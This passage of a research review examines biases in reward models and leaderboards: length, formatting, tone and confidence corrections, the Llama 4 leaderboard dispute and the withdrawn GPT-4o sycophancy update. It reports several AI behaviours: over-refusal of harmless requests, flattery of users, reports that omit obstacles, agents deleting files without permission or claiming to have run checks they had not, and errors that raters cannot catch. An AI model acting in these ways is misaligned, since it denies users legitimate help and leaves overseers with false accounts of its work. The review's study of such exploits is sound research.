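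A length penalty could encourage refusals, because refusals are short. Lamparth and colleagues describe something like this happening in a reward model. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) gave some training comparisons less weight so that a reward model would rely less on style. Its accuracy then fell by 44 percentage points on one group of safety tests. They traced the loss to comparisons in which a long, helpful answer had beaten a short refusal. With less weight on these, the reward model favoured short refusals even of harmless requests. In this case the reweighting did cause the change, but no one trained a policy on the reward model. It may simply have lost useful information about when to help, which would make this a case of overcorrection.

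### A correction that passes its own test

Length corrections can also fail in a way that the usual measurement does not detect. Lamparth and colleagues retested two published methods on five reward models. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) fits a smooth curve that predicts reward from length, then subtracts the predicted reward from every score. Fein and colleagues instead compare the reward model's internal activations for long and short answers, find the direction in which the activations differ, and remove it. In the retest, a small model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best one.

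Across all answers to prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Three of the five reward models also went from favouring longer answers to the same prompt to favouring shorter ones.

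In an invented example, one question gets answers of about 15 words that score about 1, and another gets answers of about 205 words that score about 3. Among the answers to each question, length makes no difference to the score. Across both questions, however, scores rise by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend penalises the longer answers to each question, which creates a preference for brevity that was not in the original scores.

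Calibration had the opposite effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Afterwards, all five reward models favoured longer answers to the same problem, and the average size of the correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.096. This may be because harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, so the fitted trend slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length.

The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. Lamparth and colleagues judged quality on AlpacaEval by a win rate that adjusts for length. Calibration improved the selected answers for two reward models, made them worse for two and had no clear effect on the fifth, and every win rate was within two points of 50%. On the maths problems, it lowered one reward model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. The method of Fein and colleagues reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models on AlpacaEval and improved the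 selected answers for four, but its win rate for the other was 46.2%, the worst result in the test.

Several of the researchers who ran the retest also developed the method that did better, so the comparison is not independent. Huang and colleagues had reported more favourable results for calibration, with gains of roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate when they trained policies on the corrected scores. The retest does establish that calibration caused the new preferences, because each reward model was compared with and without it. However, those preferences still concerned length. Lamparth and colleagues did not check the selected answers for other biases, so where quality fell, the cause could be either overcorrection or substitution.

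### Length and sycophancy

Correcting for length could also affect sycophancy if short and long answers differ in how often they side with the user. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a link in existing answers to posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models, using only posts where other Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the post, answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0).

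The result depends on how sycophancy is defined. The same models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post. When Lamparth and colleagues counted a verdict in favour of the post's author as sycophantic, the difference in length was only 15 characters and could have been due to chance. A language model, not human readers, assigned their endorsement labels.

If the link holds in a policy's own answers, the theory predicts that removing a reward for length would make endorsement more common. The GRPO experiment found no significant change in sycophancy, but it measured whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure, not whether it endorses someone's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Adversarial Reward Auditing* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), in which training a policy to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both, so a length fix might instead reduce sycophancy.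 The Reddit analysis shows that the two features can be correlated, but it involved no fix, so it doesn't show one bias replacing another.

### Old biases in newer reward models

Developers of reward models have responded to length bias by curating their training data, and Fein and colleagues examined the results. For each of many school maths problems, they collected a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then had a model expand the correct answer to about 477 words. They measured how often five reward models preferred each correct version to the incorrect answer. An older model, built on the DeBERTa architecture, chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose, while several newer models chose it less often.

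Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the data curation. That is plausible, but the older and newer models differ in many other ways, and no version of the newer models was trained on uncurated data for comparison. The newer models also don't penalize length in general. On a broader set of answers, the Skywork model from the GRPO experiment still scored longer ones somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.27). The reversal therefore concerns padded answers to maths problems, and it looks like an overcorrection of the length bias rather than a different bias that replaced it.

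Fein and colleagues also found two biases they describe as new. One is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers and calculated how much more likely each was under one language model than under a panel of others. All five reward models gave higher or lower scores to answers typical of certain language models. The correlations between relative likelihood and score were weak on average, about 0.1, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

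The other bias concerns the order of answer options. When Fein and colleagues moved the correct answer to a different position in the list, the reward models' results varied by 2 to 28%. The DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last option, and each newer model favoured at least one position over the others.

Neither the position bias nor the sensitivity to writing style appears to result from correcting length. The DeBERTa model, which still prefers verbose answers, also has a strong position bias, and its average correlation with writing style is 0.10, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 for the newer models. These are most likely old biases that no one had measured in reward models. Comparing finished models cannot show whether data curation made them somewhat stronger or weaker. Fein and colleagues also did not train policies to see whether either bias would become a habit.

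### Formatting and joint corrections

There is even less evidence about formatting fixes. *From Lists to Emojis*, by Zhang and colleagues, compared preferences before and after a fix. The preference for bold type already existed before the fix, but the preference for lists increased afterward, probably because of the fix.

Filtering the data may not remove such a preference, because Zhang and colleagues needed only a few hundred comparisons to create one. To find out what replaces lists once they no longer earn a reward, researchers would have to train a policy with the corrected reward and count its other habits. The survey by Lamparth and colleagues mentions only one paper on length that also tests formatting, *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and that test covers only the reward model.

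In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct five biases together, which should leave fewer for optimization to exploit. Their reward models improved overall, but the fix moved them further from human judgment on sycophancy. Sycophancy was one of the five targets, so this was not a switch to a feature outside the fix.

Fein and colleagues removed the directions for length, position and expressed uncertainty from their reward models at the same time. Average accuracy on a broad test fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%, the same as when they removed length alone. Sycophancy and writing style were harder to correct. When they tried to remove the direction for agreement with the user, the reward models also became less likely to favor agreement with users who were right. They consider writing style too closely tied to content for such a simple correction.

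Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, also corrected several features at once and brought the correlations between reward and three shortcuts close to zero. Lamparth and colleagues point out that Ye et al. measured this on audit data and did not check whether a trained policy had begun to exploit other features. Joint corrections have therefore worked reasonably well on the biases they target, but these experiments do not show whether such corrections prevent new ones.

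### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference training. By their standard, a work demonstrates success only if it shows that true reward rose in the trained policy and that other spurious features did not change. None reported enough evidence to show both.

In five of the works, quality fell in at least one setting. It fell in the balancing experiments by Singhal and colleagues and by Bu and colleagues. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) added a length penalty to DPO, which in one setting reduced the win rate on a summarising task from about 56% to 45%. For the calibration method of Huang and colleagues and the activation method of Fein and colleagues, the evidence of failure comes from the best-of-N retest. Inclusion in this group does not mean that a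 method usually fails. The activation method improved the selected answers for four of five reward models, and Bu and colleagues are included because of the balancing they used as a comparison, not their adaptive method.

Another twelve works reported better answers after the correction but did not measure enough other features to rule out drift. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the effect of their fix on the quality of a trained policy's answers, so the survey lists them as undetermined. The fixes in both groups may still have worked, even though they were not certified. Most of these works appeared before Lamparth and colleagues proposed the standard, and some had other aims, such as making training more stable.

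One of the twelve promising works, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026), shows what a more reassuring result might look like. Its method uses a language model to identify what makes an answer good and builds extra training examples from that. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the resulting policy had a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% for a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model. In a separate best-of-N test, refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 0.7 percentage points, though substitution may still have occurred in some other feature.

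None of the 30 works measured the trained policy's confidence. If length fixes often make models more confident, as the GRPO experiment suggests they can, earlier fixes could have caused the same problem without anyone noticing. Anyone who finds overconfidence in one of those models would have to retrain it without the fix to learn whether the fix caused it.

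## Successive corrections on public leaderboards and in deployed assistants

Laboratory studies usually test one fix in one set of training runs. Public leaderboards have revised their scores many times since 2024, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. These cases cover a longer period but have no matched version without the fix for comparison. A leaderboard correction is also less direct than a length penalty in training, because it changes a model's behavior only if developers train with the corrected scores in mind.

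### How AlpacaEval removed the effect of length

AlpacaEval is an automatic test for chat models with 805 fixed instructions. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares the tested model's answer to each instruction with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length or style, because people had shown similar biases in the data the designers examined. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the lack of correction became a problem once developers used the test as a leaderboard, because models could then exploit the judge's biases in ways that would probably not have worked on people.

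A one-line instruction about how much detail to give could change a model's win rate substantially. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. The request for detail also raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 15.8% that an older version of GPT-4 got for its ordinary answers.

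The correction that Dubois and colleagues introduced is a logistic regression with three terms:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big((\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the tested model $m$ and the baseline $b$. In the second, $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so making a very long answer even longer adds little. Each model has its own weight on length, $\phi_m$. The third term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline. Dubois and colleagues get the length-controlled win rate by setting the second term to zero and averaging the resulting probability over all the instructions.

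Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (a first term of −0.4), its answers are one standard deviation longer, its weight on length is 1, and the third term is zero. Its ordinary win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.76)$, about 59%, and its length-controlled win rate is $\sigma(-0.4)$, about 40%. The regression removes all 19 points whether the extra text was padding or useful detail.

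With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. The correction stabilized other models less. The older GPT-4's range fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2, although it shrank relative to that model's win rate, which was higher after the correction. Some of the remaining variation may be deserved, since a terse answer can leave out something the user needed. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found the correction incomplete. Its researchers trained a small Llama 3 model to write to a requested length, and could move its length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% just by changing the length they requested.

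The correction moved one older version of GPT-4 up 20 places and a Mistral-based model, whose answers were more than twice as long, down eight. Open models that had gone through RLHF lost the most, which fits the idea that their developers had optimized for a judge that favored long answers. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Human voters also favor long answers, so closer agreement with them is only partial evidence that the corrected score measures quality.

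### A loophole that the correction created

Dubois and colleagues also looked for ways to cheat the corrected score. They took a set of GPT-4 answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. Because the model then loses when its answers are short, the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate for answers of normal length. The altered set had a win rate of 3.7% on the uncorrected test and 25.9% on the length-controlled test. A mild penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

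This is an unusually clear case of an exploit that a fix created, because cutting answers short gains nothing on the uncorrected test. It was a deliberate attack by researchers, though, rather than a habit that a model learned in training. It also didn't help, since the GPT-4 versions on the leaderboard scored at least 30% with complete answers. The same trick gained 40.8 points under a different correction, in which Dubois and colleagues calculated the win rate separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's and averaged the two.

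Length control did not correct the judge's other biases. Models could still benefit from GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for bold type, which Zhang and colleagues measured, and from any preference it had for answers like its own. Dubois and colleagues knew of list bias and self-preference and pointed out that terms for them could be added to the regression. In a preliminary check, they judged self-preference to be smaller than the differences between models. In September 2026, Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, reported that language-model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Self-preference was not a new problem, since researchers had recorded it before the length correction existed.

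### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows a visitor two anonymous answers to the visitor's own question and asks which is better. The votes feed a Bradley-Terry model like the one behind reward models, except that each language model gets one overall strength instead of a score for each answer. In August 2024 the research organisation LMSYS, which then ran the site, noticed that some rankings looked odd. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above several larger ones, and Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the response, which was to add style to the formula:

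$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a model's strength and $f_k$ is the number of tokens, list items, headings or pieces of bold text in an answer. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but small between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put every feature on a common scale and estimated all the strengths and style coefficients together. Each feature has one coefficient shared by all models, unlike in AlpacaEval's correction.

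| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

When the regression includes all four features, an answer that leads by one standard deviation on length wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. The same lead on lists raises the win rate by less than one percentage point. But when LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The measured size of a bias therefore depends on which other biases the regression includes, and a coefficient can change between two analyses even if voters have not changed.

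The effect on individual models was larger than the small formatting coefficients might suggest.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

If a leaderboard had corrected only for length, GPT-4o mini would have ranked eighth, and a later correction for formatting would have moved it down to eleventh. All four rankings come from the same votes on the same answers, so the later drop could not have been one exploit replacing another, though it would have looked that way from outside. The formatting effect was there from the start and became visible when LMSYS added formatting to the regression.

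LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis only finds associations, which is its main weakness. A model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to be right, so the length coefficient includes some real quality. Randomized trials that changed only the style of an answer would separate the effect of style from that of quality, and LMSYS said it hoped to run them.

### The Llama 4 dispute

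In April 2025 a dispute arose because Meta had entered a version of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, on the leaderboard that differed from the version it released. The leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and criticised Meta for not making this clearer, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025). They published more than 2,000 of the disputed comparisons, added the released version to the site and promised to change their rules.

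Later that month, academic and industry researchers criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, reports their finding that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many variants is a form of best-of-N sampling in which each sample is a whole model and voters replace the reward model. Even if all 27 were equally good, the top score would on average be about two standard errors too high by chance. If they differed in style, the choice would also favour whatever style voters liked. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed several of the paper's other figures, including the share of open models on the leaderboard, which the paper put at 8.8% and LMArena at 40.9%.

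Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address part of this problem. If a developer wants a ranking at launch for a model that was available early on the site, it must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Arena also labels scores from anonymous testing "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release, which should remove most of the effect of luck. But developers may still test several variants in private, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help improve their models. If a variant scores well because voters like its style, new votes won't correct for that.

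### Controls for tone, position and factual errors

On 22 April 2025, two weeks after the Llama 4 statement, LMArena published a second style correction, called sentiment control, because recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones. It added controls for the number of emojis and for tone, which another language model rated on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some visitors ask chatbots to insult them. With the wider set of controls, the experimental Llama 4 model and xAI's Grok 3 fell in the ranking, and the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

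The timing makes it doubtful that correcting for length and formatting led to the later rise in cheerfulness, although the sequence seems to fit the open-ended view. According to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the site adopted style control as its default view in May 2025, a month after the sentiment post. When the expressive models appeared, the ranking that most visitors saw still gave full credit for length and formatting. Some developers may have trained with the style-controlled ranking in mind anyway, but they could add enthusiasm without giving up lists. It is at least as likely that voters had always liked a warm tone and that developers were getting better at supplying it.

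Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records other revisions. In August 2025 the operators turned style control off by default for models that search the web, because style affected votes on those models differently. In May 2026 they began to count votes from ordinary conversations that the site had turned into comparisons partway through. These votes had two biases that Arena described as new. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

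Both biases came from a new way of collecting votes, not from an earlier fix. At least one of them, the company advantage, had a precedent about ten months before it got its own correction. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 models did better in follow-up comparisons when the previous winning answer had also come from a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

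The changelog also shows that measures that don't rely on votes need repairs. Arena had scored the "steerability" of AI agents by checking whether a model fixed a mistake as soon as the user pointed it out. Models therefore had more chances to earn credit if they made more mistakes, and earned none if they got things right the first time. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge.

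In July 2026 Arena argued that style is a legitimate part of communication, and that the concern is that polish may hide mistakes. It therefore extracted more than two million checkable claims from past comparisons, had search agents estimate the probability that each was true, and offered an optional ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25% and votes the rest. Most of the models that voters like best lose points as the weight on accuracy rises, and accuracy has only a weak positive correlation with votes. Unlike a style control, this adjustment does not need a list of the habits that win votes, but it detects only habits that accompany false claims, so it would miss padding or praise with no checkable content.

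### Whether the effects of style have shrunk

The available data show no sign that votes depend less on length and formatting than they did in 2024, as they should if leaderboards had exhausted these biases. LMArena's analysis of votes up to July 2025 describes the style coefficients as fairly stable. *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which introduced a rival leaderboard in 2025, found strong preferences for longer and more formatted answers. That leaderboard also controls for how long an answer takes to load. *What Wins a Vote?* (October 2026) examined about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, a French government-backed site. The two most consistent correlates of winning were bold type and a varied vocabulary, which is not on Arena's list of style features.

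The newest coefficients come from an experiment by Huang and colleagues. Ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same base model, and people compared the assistants blind, at a conference and online. The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and trained for another three days before a second round of voting. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
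|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headings | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

Lists appear to matter far more than in 2024, but the comparison is rough. The voters and models were different, each new estimate rests on about a thousand votes, and the coefficient for bold type fell from clearly positive to zero within a couple of weeks. The safest reading is that voters still favor length and formatting. In the first round, voters who had a preference chose the longer answer 72% of the time.

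These effects might persist because removing the credit for length from a score does not change voters' tastes, so the bias remains available to anyone who trains on raw votes. For example, the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash first produced an assistant whose typical answer was 61 tokens long. In the second round of the experiment, after the agent had seen the votes, its new assistant's typical answer was 508 tokens long, and the style-controlled gap to a reference model from NVIDIA narrowed from 207 points to 35. The style-controlled rating already subtracts the average benefit of length, so much of the gain probably came from replacing answers that had been too short to be useful.

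Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to the reference model, while performance on standard benchmarks barely changed and had no clear relation to the change in ratings. One assistant became much more willing to help with harmful requests, and its score on a test of such help rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Huang and colleagues did not give any agent three more days without the votes, so the experiment cannot show whether the feedback caused this or any further training would have.

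### The GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

Flattery has a better-documented history in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind most ChatGPT conversations. The new version praised users too readily, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt within days to reduce the damage, and on 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

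OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Its fuller account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that training combines several separately weighted reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the memory feature sometimes made the problem worse.

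An invented example shows how a modest change in weights can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a plain one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. With only the primary signal, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that writes both kinds equally often, the exact solution from the first section gives flattering answers about 5% of the time. If the weights are instead 60% primary and 40% thumbs, flattery has a net advantage of 0.02 and its share rises to about 55%. Each signal still scores the answers as before, but flattery increases because something that had held it back lost influence, as happened with confidence in the three-feature example.

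OpenAI's update was meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data, not to fix a single bias, so the resulting problem was not bias substitution. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately, and the problem appeared only when the changes were combined. Developers who check corrections one at a time could miss a similar harmful interaction.

OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within about a week, too short a time for users' expectations or the world around them to change much. The evidence is therefore stronger than in most product histories, and there is little doubt that the update caused the flattery. The withdrawal does not show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal.

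The account also shows how one fault can go unnoticed while people focus on another. Offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but did not test for it when deciding whether to launch. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy specifically. OpenAI launched the update based on the user data. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to the process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the numbers look good.

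### Later models and other developers

By November 2026 OpenAI was testing its models for much more than flattery. When it announced GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol that month, it reported that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding tool Codex made these omissions much less common.

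The comparison shows only that one fault shrank and another grew. It doesn't show that training against improper actions caused the omissions, because the models may have differed in many other ways. Omitting obstacles could also be a rater exploit, since a report without them reads like a report of finished work, but establishing this would require evidence that the omissions raised the models' ratings.

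In October 2026, Arena found similar faults when it compared 27 models from several developers across 90,000 real agent sessions. Newer generations generally behaved better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run.

Arena's accuracy data also provide a rough version history for other companies. xAI's Grok 4 was fairly accurate, the Grok 4.1 models were much less so, and later versions recovered, though one of them, Grok 4.3, was far less popular with voters. Google's most accurate models are still the Gemini 2.5 series, although its newer ones are more popular. Anthropic's most accurate Opus model was version 4.5, from November 2025, until Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have become more popular with voters at nearly every company, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more accurate.

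This pattern would fit an exploit that wins votes but reduces accuracy, and it would also fit several harmless explanations. A newer model may attempt harder questions or make more specific claims, and people may prefer it for abilities unrelated to facts. None of these version histories records a particular correction before a decline, so they cannot show that one exploit replaced another.

### Users who change while the model does not

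Complaints about a new version are even harder to interpret, because the people who complain also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, whose study of ratings from 2023 appeared in the first section, examined this change in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). The paper uses 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that time. Voters could choose a winner, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share who said both were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the period, and in fourteen pairs with many votes in both years it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

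Individual voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, so newcomers alone do not explain the rise. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues think that people judge a model against the best they expect from AI in general, so a model that stays the same seems to get worse. The models on the site improved over the period, and a typical one from August 2024 would have beaten a typical one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%).

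Comparisons were much steadier, and the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend in 2024. This difference matters for the GPT-4o case because a thumbs-down rates a single answer and, like a "both are bad" vote, doesn't say which answer is better. If ChatGPT users have also become harder to please, the same click means something different from one year to the next, and mixing old and new clicks in one reward signal would make that change look like a difference in quality. Chen and colleagues did not study ChatGPT's buttons, so this is an extrapolation.

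Rising standards could make a finite set of faults look endless. Once a developer removes the worst habit, users may start to object to one they used to tolerate. And if a company makes its assistant more reserved and then warmer again, the second change may be a matter of taste rather than a fix for a new exploit. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that no single default can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week, so a warmer or cooler version will disappoint someone even if it exploits nobody.

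A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by keeping old versions available. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that from each model's trend. This adjustment reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A company that showed users an unlabelled older version beside the new one, before and after a fix, could tell a real decline from a rise in standards. It could also test the older version for a habit that nobody had thought to measure before the fix.

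## Confident wording and errors that raters cannot check

Some exploits work only until someone points them out. A rater who learns that bullet points have been swaying their choices can discount the formatting. A warning about false claims helps much less, because the rater may not be able to tell which claims are false. This difference affects whether developers should expect new exploits to stop appearing.

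### Taste and ignorance

Exploits of taste depend on features the rater can see, such as lists, compliments or padding, while exploits of ignorance depend on errors the rater can't detect, such as an invented statistic or a program that fails on large inputs.

Exploits that rely on raters' stylistic preferences could run out. Lists remain recognizable as models improve, so a correction for them should keep working, and developers can add each habit they discover to the raters' instructions. There may be many such habits, though. Length effects have persisted on public leaderboards, but this doesn't settle whether these exploits will run out, because style controls changed the scores without changing the voters' preferences.

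A model can keep exploiting a rater's ignorance until the rater can check its claims. Correcting one false medical claim, for example, doesn't help the rater check the next. More time, better tools or more expertise can help raters check more claims, but a more capable model may take on harder questions whose answers they can't check. These errors also make the finite and open-ended views harder to separate, because raters might have a single bias, a tendency to believe whatever sounds right, that a model could exploit with an unlimited number of different errors.

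Training can increase the share of errors that raters miss, even if raters don't prefer those errors to correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% contain an error the rater notices and 10% contain an error the rater misses. The rater scores answers with noticed errors 0 and all others 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, the exact solution from the first section raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 82%, but the rater now misses 93% of the remaining errors, up from 20%. If answers with hidden errors instead score 1.5, perhaps because invented evidence can be tidier than real evidence, only 40% of answers are correct after training, and the rater approves 99% of all answers.

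Raters favor confident wording partly out of taste and partly out of ignorance. Any rater can tell that an answer sounds certain, but only those who can check the answer know whether the certainty is justified.

### Mistakes in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 answers and another group to rate the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusals of reasonable requests lowered the ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less. Crowdworkers agreed more about refusals than about factual errors (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), as one would expect if refusals are easy to see and facts take work to check.

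To test the effect of tone, the researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who rated the answers. Because the instructions might also change how many mistakes a model makes, the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in authoritative answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

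The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard, and the models date from 2023. Still, the experiment shows why confident wording is harder to correct for than list formatting. A rater who knows about the effect can try to discount the tone, but must then find the mistakes that the tone made harder to notice.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings, at 0.68. Part of this correlation may be justified, since a model may sound surer when it has a better answer. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same rated quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness faster than quality, because the two models also differed in other ways.

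### Reward models that prefer high confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) held quality constant by making two copies of the same answer. They added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the original comparison data had marked the answer as worse.

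They tried two corrections. One gives the reward model further training, in which it learns to prefer high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that people rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence $s$ (rescaled to lie between 0 and 1), scores the bare answer as $\hat r$, and compares that with a running average $\Delta$ of recent scores:

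$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. The signs reverse for an answer one point below average.

Both corrections improved calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy, in two models with seven or eight billion parameters. Compared with ordinary RLHF, the retrained reward model cut one model's calibration error on school maths problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Calibration was worse in a control run that included requests for confidence scores during training but kept the uncorrected reward model, so the correction itself made a difference.

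Neither method needs an answer key, which makes both easier to apply, but they count an answer as good if people chose it or the reward model scores it highly. If raters preferred a persuasive wrong answer, the correction teaches the model to be confident in it. The methods remove the bias toward high stated confidence but don't help raters catch errors they cannot check.

The formula is also linear in $s$, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating full confidence when its answer is expected to beat the average and no confidence when it is expected to fall short. This gives the model no incentive to state 70% confidence when 70% is accurate. A penalty on the squared gap between stated confidence and the actual outcome would provide that incentive, but computing it requires knowing whether the answer was right.

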